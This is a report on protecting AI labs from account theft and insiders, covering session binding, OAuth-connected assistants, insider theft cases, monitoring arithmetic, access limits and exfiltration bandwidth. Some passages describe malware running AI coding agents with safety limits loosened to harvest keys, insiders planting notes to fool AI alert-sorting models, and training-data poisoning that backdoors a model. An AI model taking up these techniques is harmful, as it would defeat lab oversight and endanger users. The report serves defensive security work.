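DBSC reached Chrome on Windows early in 2026. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced on 28 May that it was on by default there for users of Google Workspace, the company's business email and documents service. Macs are further behind. Helme, a security researcher, reported that Chrome began adding DBSC gradually on macOS from version 147, and found that Google had put his own Mac in a comparison group with a component that DBSC needs switched off. When a browser doesn't support DBSC, the session continues with an ordinary cookie and shows no error, so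 a lab has to check which sessions are protected. The website must support DBSC too, so it won't cover every outside service that a lab uses.

Single sign-on is a bigger gap for a lab. The session with the login service may be tied to the laptop while the sessions it opens in the code repository and chat are not, so a thief would steal those instead. Ackerman and colleagues say they are extending DBSC to cover these sessions. They are also considering a software version for computers without a suitable chip, which would presumably be easier to defeat.

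DBSC doesn't stop a fake page that relays a login, because it creates its key on whichever computer logs in, and in a relayed login that is the attacker's. A lab needs passkeys to stop fake pages and DBSC to stop attackers from using copied cookies. Neither stops malware that stays on the laptop and works through the employee's own browser, but the attacker must then keep the malware running instead of copying a file and leaving.

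In December 2025, the US agency NIST released draft guidance for federal agencies and their cloud suppliers for comment, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). The draft covers how systems protect and cancel tokens, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

### Contractors and their employers

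These measures depend on the lab controlling how people log in. A contractor may sign in with their own employer's account and laptop, and that employer may have few of these protections. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents*, a summary of Verizon's 2026 report, reports that only 23 per cent of outside suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Verizon traced many of the breaches that came through suppliers to missing second factors, old credentials that nobody had replaced, and accounts with more access than they needed.

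The safest arrangement is to treat contractors like staff and give them a lab account, a hardware key and a lab-managed laptop. This costs perhaps a couple of thousand dollars a person, which is trivial for someone evaluating an unreleased model but hard to justify for hundreds of people who label data for a few weeks. For the data labelers, a lab can require their employer's login to meet the lab's standard, or let them work only through a remote desktop on the lab's computers. A remote desktop keeps files off the contractor's laptop, though malware on the laptop could still record the screen. None of these measures would have stopped the contractor in the Mythos case from sharing access on purpose.

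### Connected applications and AI assistants

Employees also give software access to their accounts. When someone connects a calendar tool or an AI assistant to their work email, they approve a request on the login page, and the email service issues the tool its own token. This system, called OAuth, lets people connect tools without giving their passwords to other companies. The tool's maker keeps the token on its own servers and can use it at any time without the employee present. The employee's passkey protects only the approval step. Tying browser sessions to the employee's laptop doesn't help, because the token was never on the laptop.

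Vercel, a web hosting company, lost data this way in 2026. An employee had used a work account to sign up for an AI office assistant from a startup called Context.ai, and had granted it "Allow All" permissions. An intruder appears to have used a stolen token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace, according to a Context.ai statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The startup added that Vercel wasn't a customer, and that Vercel's own settings seem to have allowed the employee to grant such broad permissions. The intruder then moved into Vercel's internal systems and began going through the settings that customers store with Vercel, according to Trend Micro.

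Rescana, a security vendor, traces the breach to February, when an infostealer infected a Context.ai employee's computer. Its account of the next steps differs from the two companies' own, so that link is less certain than the rest. If Rescana is right, malware on a computer at one small company gave attackers access to the systems of another that had never bought its product. TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach* reports that Vercel thinks the same theft may have affected hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations.

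An AI lab is more exposed to this than most companies, because its staff like trying new AI tools. Descope cites a Verizon finding that 45 per cent of employees regularly use AI on company devices, two-thirds of them through personal accounts. A lab can set its email and code services so that staff can't connect an application until the security team has approved it and the permissions it requests. It also needs to review existing connections, since the Vercel employee's approval would have stayed valid until somebody cancelled it. Banning everything tends to push staff towards their personal accounts, where the lab can see and control less.

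Malware can use an AI assistant on an employee's computer without logging in to anything, because the assistant already has the employee's access. Help Net Security's account of Microsoft's report describes malware from August 2025 that looked for AI coding tools on the infected machine, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and ran them with their safety limits loosened to search for passwords and keys. It leaked about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. Yubico and Okta suggest requiring a key touch or fingerprint before an AI agent acts on someone's behalf. That might work for rare, serious actions such as publishing code, but an engineer whose agent asks fifty times a day will soon touch the key without checking the request.

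### How much a leaked password still matters

If a lab accepts only passkeys on managed devices, with no password to fall back on, passwords leaked in old breaches pose little risk to it. The 120 live passwords in the imaginary lab would not give an attacker access to anything behind its main login. Searching breach records would still be worthwhile to find systems that someone forgot to put behind that login, such as an old test server, and to check suppliers' accounts. But it would hardly matter whether an engineer reused a password on a hobby forum, so the lab would have much less reason to look into its staff's personal accounts.

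Infostealer records remain useful because they reveal an infected computer as well as a password. If it is a work laptop, the lab should still respond in full, whatever login method it uses, because the malware ran on a device the lab trusts. An infected home computer is less urgent if the lab really does block unmanaged devices, though a synchronised passkey or a connected assistant may still link it to work. Most labs will have passkeys for most staff and a few accounts that still accept passwords. They need to know which accounts those are, because an old leaked password calls for a quick response only there.

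## How can a lab spot an employee who misuses legitimate access?

Passkeys, managed laptops and short sessions check that the right person is logging in, so they don't help when that person is the thief. To catch an employee misusing an account, a lab has to look at what the account does, and sometimes at what the employee does away from the computer. Cases at Google, OpenAI and xAI show how people have been caught so far and how long it took.

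### Three cases

#### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a Chinese startup was trying to recruit him, as Hals reported in *La condamnation d'un ancien ingénieur de Google pour vol de secrets*. The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. The Justice Department said when it announced the indictment in 2024 that he had moved them from Google's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with AI companies in China.

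According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and May 2023. He first copied text from Google's documents into the Notes app on his company laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Software scanning uploads for Google's own files would have found only new PDFs. The uploads averaged about three a day, and Google didn't notice them.

Google noticed another upload, made in December 2023, within about a week. Ding told the company's investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched for any other confidential material and deleted it. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own AI company. It locked his laptop and searched his older network activity only after learning this. The search uncovered the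 year of uploads, 19 months after the first one. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China.

Google's logs already contained the evidence, and its monitoring had raised a correct alert. Google closed the matter after hearing a plausible explanation and reopened it only after news from outside the company.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding meant his actions to benefit the Chinese government or knew that they would. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.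 Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives his fine as $2,500, while Business Today (2026) gives it as $25,000.

According to Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". That helped Ding in court, but it is worrying for other companies, because a more careful thief could presumably go unnoticed for even longer than he did at Google.

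#### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the team was making a routine check. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He has pleaded not guilty.

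*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) describes the evidence in the FBI's affidavit. About six weeks before the discovery, Alfozan allegedly asked an internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people and where outside partners usually met. Camera footage showed him near the conference room on ten days in September, including for about four hours on 28 September, the day someone compiled the recorder's software. The room had no camera until early October, when a new one allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. He left a bag in a printer room the same day, and security staff found his ID and a second recording board in it.

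According to Antena 3, prosecutors also say he repeatedly asked Codex about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. All these questions would have been in OpenAI's logs. Gioino asked OpenAI whether anything had alerted it to the questions before the recorder was found, but it had not replied by the time her article was published.

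OpenAI couldn't recover any files from the recorder's memory card. Prosecutors say they later found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations from throughout September on Alfozan's computer, according to a filing described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). He had apparently uploaded some of them to Dropbox. OpenAI had estimated that the recorder was installed around 28 September. If both dates are right, someone had been recording there for weeks with an earlier device, or by some other means, and nobody noticed.

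Alfozan's intent is disputed. His lawyers have described him as an over-curious tinkerer and deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government. The October indictment charges him with intercepting conversations, but not with espionage or theft of trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026), whose headline treats his guilt as settled. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets, then told a hearing a week later that his computer held trade-secret material, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The judge at that hearing released him on a $1 million bond, and prosecutors asked the court to reverse that decision, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke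 Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. That may well be true, but the alleged method didn't involve downloading anything, so software that looks for unusual file copying would not have flagged it.

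#### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, on 28 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) contains claims for breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, unlawful access to data and fraud. Li had joined in February 2024 after a doctorate at Stanford. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential material from his work laptop to personal storage, on the same day that he completed a sale of about $7 million of company shares, according to TechNadu's *Elon Musk’s xAI Files Lawsuit Against Former Engineer*. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI.

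He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, then deleted his browser history and system logs. xAI had enough evidence to send him a demand letter by 11 August, 17 days after the alleged copying. PPC Land reports that xAI also alleges he changed important account passwords that day and later said he couldn't remember them. According to the complaint, he admitted the theft in a handwritten document during meetings with xAI that his criminal lawyer attended.

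In a later version of its separate suit against OpenAI, xAI alleged that Li had uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal iCloud and GitHub accounts. It also alleged that he opened those accounts from OpenAI's network after changing jobs, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden. These claims all come from xAI, which is suing both Li and a competitor. If they are accurate, xAI noticed the copying within weeks, but too late to get the files back, because it could not be sure where the copies were.

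These cases are a poor guide to how often insiders get caught. Ding started a company publicly, Li left for a rival, and the recorder was a physical object that somebody could find. An employee who stayed in the job, copied a little each month and passed the material to a patient buyer would be much less likely to appear in a court record.

### Access logs

In Ding's case, the access logs were most useful after Google already had a reason to suspect him. Searching one person's history for a known problem is far easier than finding one suspicious history among thousands.

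Google needed logs going back 19 months to find Ding's earlier uploads. With only 90 days of logs, it would have found just the last upload and might have believed his explanation.

The logs also have to be out of the employee's reach. Li could allegedly delete the records on his own laptop, so a lab should copy each entry to a separate server as it is made and treat any gap in the entries as an alert.

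Questions typed to AI assistants are a new kind of record that can show what someone wanted from a calendar, while a file log shows only that they opened it. Alfozan's alleged questions about where outside partners met look suspicious now, but at the time they would have looked like those of anyone arranging a meeting. A lab's staff probably ask thousands of similar questions a week, and the law restricts how closely an employer may read employees' questions.

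### Controls on copying data out

Data loss prevention software checks what leaves a work computer by upload, email or USB drive, and blocks or reports anything that breaks a rule. Some rules cover content, such as files that carry a confidential label or match a known document. Converting material to PDF, as Ding did, or renaming and compressing files, as Li allegedly did, can defeat these rules, and a determined engineer can usually find another way.

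Rules about the destination are harder to evade. A lab can block uploads to every service it hasn't approved, but employees may still be able to send files to personal accounts on the approved ones. Ding used a personal account on Google's own cloud service, which Google could hardly block for its staff. Li allegedly used accounts on iCloud and GitHub, which many engineers have open all day. The software therefore has to distinguish work accounts from personal accounts on the same site. Even then, it won't catch a direct transfer between two nearby devices unless the laptop itself blocks it. xAI says another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, took code this way.

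OpenAI, which has a team dedicated to insider risk, tightened its access controls in 2025. The Financial Times reported that July that the company had begun blocking internet connections unless someone approved them, kept some of its technology on isolated computers, and had put fingerprint scanners on certain rooms. It also reported that staff could discuss some projects in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. According to the newspaper, the changes sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained that model partly on answers from OpenAI's models.

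Blocking connections by default is probably the most valuable of these measures for protecting weights and code, because it also stops a thief who has taken over an honest employee's account. It doesn't prevent someone from recording audio with a microphone. Prosecutors also say they found a photograph of a confidential term sheet on Alfozan's phone, and software on a work computer can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

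It is hard to judge how well copying controls work in general, because failures may lead to court cases, while nobody outside the company hears about blocked attempts.

### Behavioural monitoring

Behavioural monitoring compares an account's activity with its usual activity or that of similar accounts. The software builds a baseline from several weeks of logs, using measures such as working hours, the number of files opened and the systems used. It then scores each new day by how far it differs from the baseline, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold set by the security team.

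Suppose an engineer opens 40 documents on a typical day, with a standard deviation of 15. A day with 400 documents is 24 standard deviations above the average, and any reasonable monitoring system would flag it. Three extra documents a day, roughly the rate at which Ding uploaded files, is only a fifth of a standard deviation. A threshold that low would be impractical because nearly everyone would cross it every week. If the thief starts slowly and the software keeps updating its baseline, the software will also come to treat the theft as normal.

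Honest employees often depart from their baselines of normal activity, for example when they change projects, work late before a release or return from parental leave to a backlog of messages. New staff have no baseline. Engineers now also let AI agents work through their accounts, and an agent may open more files in an hour than its owner does in a month. Unless a lab logs agents separately from the people they work for, the number of files opened will be a poor sign of misuse.

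#### The CERT dataset

Researchers can rarely test these systems on real thefts. Companies don't like to share staff logs, and few know which of their staff are malicious insiders. Much of the published research therefore uses a synthetic dataset from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It contains the logins, emails, web visits, file copies and USB use of an invented company's staff, including a few malicious insiders.

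In one scenario, an employee starts logging in after hours, copies files to a USB drive and uploads data to WikiLeaks. In another, an employee browses job sites, then takes data on a USB drive before leaving. In a third, an administrator with a grudge plants software that records the boss's typing, then uses the boss's account to send everyone an alarming email.

The dataset is useful for comparing two detectors because everyone can run the same test and check the results against known answers. It is much less useful for predicting how either would perform at a lab. A program generated the staff's normal behaviour, so the data contains fewer of the odd but innocent weeks that cause false alarms in real offices. The simulated events date from 2010 and 2011, before staff kept most of their work in cloud services or handed tasks to AI agents. The storyline about a job-hunting thief somewhat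 resembles the allegations against Li, but none of the storylines involves a recorder behind a television or a year of small uploads disguised as notes.

A lab can therefore use scores on the dataset to decide which detectors to try, and can probably skip any that score poorly. Before relying on a detector, the lab should run it on its own logs and have trusted staff simulate thefts without telling the people who handle the alerts.

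### Decoy files

A decoy is a file, account or access key that nobody needs for their work, so any use of it is worth investigating. A lab might leave a document with a tempting name in a shared folder and log everyone who opens it. It might also put a fake access key in a code repository and set up an alert for when someone tries it, even from a computer outside the lab's network.

Decoys should produce far fewer false alarms than behavioural monitoring, because the lab doesn't have to decide what normal behaviour looks like. Some innocent people will still open decoys out of curiosity, and search tools and AI agents that read whole folders will open them constantly. A fake key is better than a fake document for avoiding these alarms, since a program may read the key but won't normally use it.

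Decoys work less well against employees because they catch people who explore. A thief using a stolen login often has to search for what is valuable and may well pick up a fake key, but an employee already knows what is valuable. Ding took material about systems close to his own work, and people who steal only what they use every day may never come across a decoy. There is very little published evidence on how many real insiders decoys have caught, so the case for them rests mainly on their low cost.

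### Reports from colleagues and checks at the exit

The best evidence that colleagues notice misconduct comes from ordinary fraud. In *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases of people defrauding their employers. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and about half the tips came from employees. Colleagues probably catch a smaller share of data thefts, because fraud leaves victims and missing money, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place.

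Coworkers can notice things that logs don't capture. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge knew that Ding wasn't in the office. Scanning it may have seemed a harmless favour, but asking the security team about it could have started the investigation weeks earlier. A lab can make it easier for staff to raise such questions by asking them to report particular acts, such as badge sharing or unfamiliar devices in meeting rooms. If it asks them to report "suspicious people", it will get reports based on grudges and prejudice.

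The weeks around a resignation deserve special attention. In the real cases CERT's researchers studied, many people who stole their employers' intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Li's alleged copying came three days before he resigned. When someone gives notice, a lab can review what their account has copied in recent months, cut its access to sensitive projects, and collect their laptop before the last day. A 30-day review would have caught Ding's last upload but none of the earlier ones, so it makes sense to go back a year or more for people who worked on the most valuable projects.

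Many companies also ask departing employees to sign a statement that they have returned everything. Ding signed a similar statement while still employed, and xAI's claims against Li include breach of a termination certificate. A signed statement strengthens the company's case in court but does very little to help it detect theft.

### AI models that sort alerts

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can read carefully. Brockman wrote in August 2026 that AI models at OpenAI now sort almost all initial security alerts before a person gets involved. The company is connecting some alerts to limited automatic responses, but people still make the most important decisions. These are security alerts of every kind, and he doesn't say how many concern staff.

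Unlike a simple threshold, a model can look for a legitimate explanation for unusual access. If an engineer opens 400 documents in one night, the model can check whether a manager assigned a migration project that afternoon, whether the documents belong to that project, and whether the copies stayed inside the company. It then writes a summary for a person to judge. Brockman advises other companies to start by having an agent review alerts that people have already resolved, while people make every decision, and only later to let it close narrowly defined false positives by itself.

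That order is sensible because a mistake in an automatically closed alert would go unnoticed. A lab should also have people re-examine a random sample of the alerts the model closed, to find out what it misses. OpenAI, which sells the models, has published no error rates for its own alert sorting.

OpenAI also said its models helped it understand the recorder in the Alfozan case and where it had come from, and so identify the employee, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *OpenAI Says Employee Planted “Sophisticated” Recording Device In Office* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and that badge logs or camera footage might have identified the employee just as well. Prosecutors' public evidence consists largely of camera footage, chatbot logs and the contents of a bag.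 The models may have led investigators to that evidence sooner, but outsiders can't tell.

This method is easier to evade at an AI lab than at a bank, because some of the monitored employees build the monitoring models and know what wording makes them less likely to flag an action. An engineer might leave a convincing note in a project file to explain a large download. The lab should let the sorting model rely on a record only if the person under review couldn't have written it.

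### Why most of the people a detector flags are innocent

Suppose two of a lab's 5,000 staff misuse their access in a given year. A detector flags 90 per cent of these people and, over the year, wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average, it will flag 1.8 guilty people (0.9 × 2) and about 50 innocent ones (0.01 × 4,998), so only about 3.5 per cent of those flagged will be guilty.

Even a reasonably good detector flags mostly innocent staff, because insiders are so rare that 1 per cent of the innocent is a much larger group than 90 per cent of the guilty. The figure of two insiders a year is an assumption. If the true number were one every five years, the guilty share of flagged staff would fall to about 0.4 per cent.

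A false positive rate means little without a period of time. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a lab's 5,000 staff every working day, it would produce 50 false alerts a day, or about 12,500 a year. To produce only 50 a year, it could wrongly flag an employee only about once in every 25,000 days worked by staff. Vendors who advertise a 1 per cent false positive rate should say whether they mean per day or per year.

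A second signal helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Before any alert, the odds that a given employee is an insider are 1 to 2,499. The detector's alert is 90 times as likely for an insider as for anyone else, so an alert raises the odds to about 1 to 28. A second signal, perhaps an upload to a personal account, might appear for half of insiders and 2 per cent of other staff. That makes it 25 times as likely for an insider, so the odds become roughly even when both signals appear.

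The table applies the same arithmetic to several rules for opening an investigation. Every detection rate in it is an assumption.

| Rule | Insiders caught, of 2 | Innocent people flagged | Guilty share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Either signal is enough | 1.9 | 149 | 1.3% |
| Both signals, independent | 0.9 | 1 | 47% |
| Both signals, but the second also appears for 30% of the innocent people already flagged | 0.9 | 15 | 6% |
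| Detector, then an AI review that clears 90% of the innocent and 10% of the guilty | 1.6 | 5 | 24% |
| Decoy that catches 20% of insiders and 0.01% of others | 0.4 | 0.5 | 44% |

Requiring both signals removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also misses more than half the insiders. Signals are also rarely independent. An engineer with a deadline works late, opens more files and sends some of them to a home computer, all for one innocent reason. The second signal then adds much less than it seems to, as the fourth row shows. Late hours and large downloads are a weak pair. A large download and a company registered in the employee's name would be much stronger, because honest staff have no common reason for both.

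Applying the detector to a smaller group also helps. If 500 people leave the lab each year and one of them is an insider, the same detector applied only to leavers would flag about five innocent people and have a 90 per cent chance of flagging the insider, so about 15 per cent of those flagged would be guilty. This is a good reason to spend more effort on exit checks than on constantly scoring everyone.

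A lab can narrow down suspects much more easily once it knows that an incident has occurred. After OpenAI found the recorder, its investigators knew that somebody had put it there, quite possibly a member of staff. If one of 5,000 employees did it, and one clue fits 1 per cent of staff while a second, independent clue fits 2 per cent, about one innocent person will fit both (5,000 × 0.01 × 0.02). The routine check that found the recorder probably helped the investigation more than any scoring of staff behaviour could have.

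The same arithmetic explains why results on the CERT dataset look so good. In one widely used version, 70 of the 1,000 simulated employees are insiders. The detector above would flag 63 of them and about nine innocent people, so 87 per cent of those flagged would be guilty. A later version has five insiders among 4,000 employees. With the same detector, about 10 per cent of those flagged would be guilty, compared with 3.5 per cent at the 5,000-person lab.

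### What an investigation costs an innocent person

With 50 false positives a year, an honest employee has about a 5 per cent chance of being flagged at least once in five years (1 − 0.99^5). How much this matters depends on how the lab follows up. If an analyst spends an hour on the logs and finds that a new project explains the downloads, the employee loses a little privacy and never hears about it. A small team can easily manage 50 such reviews a year, or about one a week.

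An investigation does much more harm to the person under suspicion once colleagues notice it. An investigator may read private messages, take the person's laptop, question colleagues or suspend the account. If the person is cleared, that news usually spreads more slowly than the suspicion did. Dismissal is worse for the many lab staff who work in the US on employer-sponsored visas. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

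In May 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, and prosecutors accused him of sending the design of an American device to colleagues in China. Prosecutors dropped the case that September after other physicists explained that the drawings showed a different device. By then he had lost his position as head of the physics department. The investigators had the relevant emails but misunderstood them. A security team reading researchers' messages about model training could easily make the same mistake.

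Nationality is a very poor guide in these investigations. Alfozan's lawyer has urged people not to make assumptions about his client because he is Saudi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man*. Even if people from one country were three times as likely as the average employee to be insiders, which nobody has shown, about 99.9 per cent of them would be innocent. A lab that treated them all as suspects would lose some of its best researchers, and those who stayed would be much less willing to report anything.

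Other staff also react to how a lab treats the people it accuses. In the weeks before the Alfozan arrest became public, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called "accessing and handling sensitive company information". The three deny mishandling or leaking anything, and wrote in an open letter that abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized", Freedom Bunker reports. OpenAI said in a memo that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but colleagues who believe the researchers' account will be slower to ask the security team awkward questions.

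Google made the opposite mistake in its first investigation of Ding, when the investigator accepted his story. Harsher questioning wouldn't necessarily have helped, since he had an answer ready, but a search of his older uploads before the interview would have shown that the answer was false. The same search would clear most of the 50 innocent people without an interview. To avoid both mistakes, a lab should search the logs thoroughly before it confronts anyone, and have a second person agree before it suspends an account, unless data is leaving at that moment.

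## How can access be limited so that one account cannot take the model?

Monitoring helps only if somebody notices in time, and Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads. A lab can also set up its systems so that no single account can reach a model's files or, if it does, send them out. These limits apply whether a thief or a disloyal employee is using the account.

### Less access, for less time

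Least privilege means giving each account only the access its work requires. Accounts accumulate permissions unless someone regularly removes the ones no longer needed. For example, an engineer who changes projects may keep access to the old project's files, and after four years the account may open far more than its owner uses. RAND includes least privilege even in its lowest security level, which is meant to stop only amateurs.

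Permissions that expire don't accumulate. Anthropic (2026) still publishes a list of controls it planned in October 2024. Under these controls, nobody would have permanent powerful access to model weights. An employee who needed that access would give a reason, touch a hardware key and wait for a colleague to approve it temporarily. Anthropic described the list as non-binding.

Suppose 200 engineers each need to handle the weights on two days in a 30-day month. If their access is permanent, a thief could use any of the 200 accounts at any time. If access expires after each day's work, only about 13 accounts would work on an average day (200 × 2/30). A patient thief could still wait for the right day or request access in the engineer's name, so requiring a colleague's approval matters more than expiry. Expiry also does little against a disloyal engineer, who gets access every month anyway.

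### A second person's consent

Two-person approval requires a second authorised person to consent to a sensitive action. When an engineer asks to read the model's weights, the system holds the request, shows a colleague exactly what the engineer wants, and proceeds only after both have confirmed with their own keys. A thief would then have to compromise two accounts, and a disloyal employee would need an accomplice. By May 2025, Anthropic had introduced such a system as one of its measures to protect weights from non-state attackers.

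In Nevo's example of 50 employees who are each 98 per cent certain to be honest, the chance of at least one thief is about 64 per cent. The chance of at least two is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49). Two thieves would also have to find each other, and one who approached the wrong colleague would reveal the plan to someone honest. If the system picks the approver at random from the other 49 employees, a request from one of two thieves would reach the other once in 49 tries on average.

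But a manager who receives 40 approval requests a day will soon approve them unread, so a lab should require approval only for rare actions. A plausible reason can also fool an honest approver, as Ding's explanation fooled Google's investigator.

The rule has to cover changes to software as well as requests to read the weights, because an engineer who can alter the program that runs the model could make it send the weights elsewhere without asking to see them. Anthropic's 2024 list therefore combines approval with mandatory review of the code in its live systems.

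Many companies also keep "break glass" access for emergency repairs when the normal controls fail. Experts told RAND that a few people in operations or legal departments may hold this access, sometimes with every encryption key, and that some of those departments know little about technology. A lab can split the emergency key between two people and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it. At level 5, RAND would abolish emergency access, so a lab that lost a key could lose its model.

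### Using a model without being able to copy it

Staff who need only a model's answers can get them through an interface, while the weights stay on the lab's servers. Researchers who study or retrain the model need more access, but they can submit jobs that run on those servers and get back only the results. A job's code could still copy part of the weights into its result, so RAND's level 3 calls for interfaces that offer only simple kinds of access and contain as little outside code as possible.

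An administrator who controls the server is harder to shut out. A server can store the weights encrypted, but it ordinarily has to decrypt them in memory to run the model, and the administrator can read that memory. Confidential computing prevents this by using special processors that keep the memory encrypted. A separate service releases the decryption key only after the hardware has proved that it is running approved software. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

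None of this stops the account from using the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident revealed by an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to run Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The month, model and two-week duration match those of the Discord group's access, so this may well be Anthropic's account of the same episode.

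Nobody took the weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The controls on copying worked, though the controls on use did not.

### How long it takes to steal two terabytes

A lab can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. The time needed to copy the files out is their size in bits divided by the connection speed. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, at eight bits to a byte. Copying it takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, a fast office connection, and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

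| Total outgoing speed | 2-terabyte model | Same model, shrunk to 500 gigabytes | 200-kilobyte document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 0.002 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 0.16 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days | 1.6 seconds |

The third column allows for a thief who stores each of the model's numbers less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. The copy would be somewhat worse but still useful.

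A theft that takes 18.5 days gives the security team many more chances to notice it than one that takes 4.4 hours, which fits into one night. If the team has a 20 per cent chance of spotting the transfer each day, it has about a 98 per cent chance of spotting it within 18 days (1 − 0.8^18). A thief could hide the transfer in ordinary traffic by using only 1 per cent of the connection, but would then need about five years.

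The limit has to apply to the total data leaving through all accounts and from every place where the lab keeps a copy of the model. If the lab instead allows each account 10 megabits per second, a thief with 20 accounts can copy the whole model in about 22 hours. If it runs the model in 1,000 places with a separate 10-megabit limit on each, someone who controls them all can take the whole model in 27 minutes by copying a different thousandth from each.

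How much the bandwidth limit hinders legitimate work depends on the kind of data involved. Text needs little bandwidth. At about four bytes a token, 10 megabits per second carries roughly 300,000 tokens a second, enough for 6,000 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Images and video need far more, as do researchers who move large datasets. This may explain part of a heated argument among the experts RAND consulted. Some thought such limits extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

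Anthropic had limits on outgoing data by May 2025. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, reports that Anthropic enforces them in the network, whereas RAND's level 4 calls for enforcement in hardware. The difference matters most for insiders, because an administrator who controls the network's settings could raise the limit. Requiring a second person to approve that change would help. A network limit also can't stop someone from carrying the files out, since a memory card smaller than a thumbnail can hold 2 terabytes. RAND's level 4 would ban personal devices near the servers.

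### Why know-how needs compartments

None of this protects algorithmic secrets. A 200-kilobyte file, large enough for a long technical report, can be sent out in a fraction of a second even over the slow connection (last column of the table).

A lab can limit how many people and accounts have access to an idea in the first place. It can do this with compartments, which are projects whose files, chat channels and meetings are open only to people on a list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartments as the central principle for protecting know-how, because they reduce how many devices hold an idea and how many people know all of it. If a lab divided its research into 20 equal projects and each researcher worked on two, a stolen account would expose about a tenth of the work. Some people would still have to combine the pieces into one model, and their accounts would remain as valuable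 as before.

### Changing a model instead of copying it

Someone with access to a lab's systems could also tamper with a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine spies who phish several engineers at an AI company and learn how it filters its training data. The spies then fill public code sites with material that passes the filter, and the model trained on it writes subtly insecure code whenever it recognises an American customer.

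The scenario is fiction, but it cites research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. Limits on outgoing data don't stop this attack, because the attacker sends data in. The lab needs to restrict who can change training data and models, and keep logs that nobody can edit. Two-person approval helps against both theft and tampering if the lab requires it for changes as well as copying.

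### Controls at each of RAND's levels

The table lists the measures from RAND's 2024 study that are most relevant to a single account, along with the corresponding measures for know-how from the 2026 follow-up.

| Level | Model weights | Know-how |
|---|---|---|
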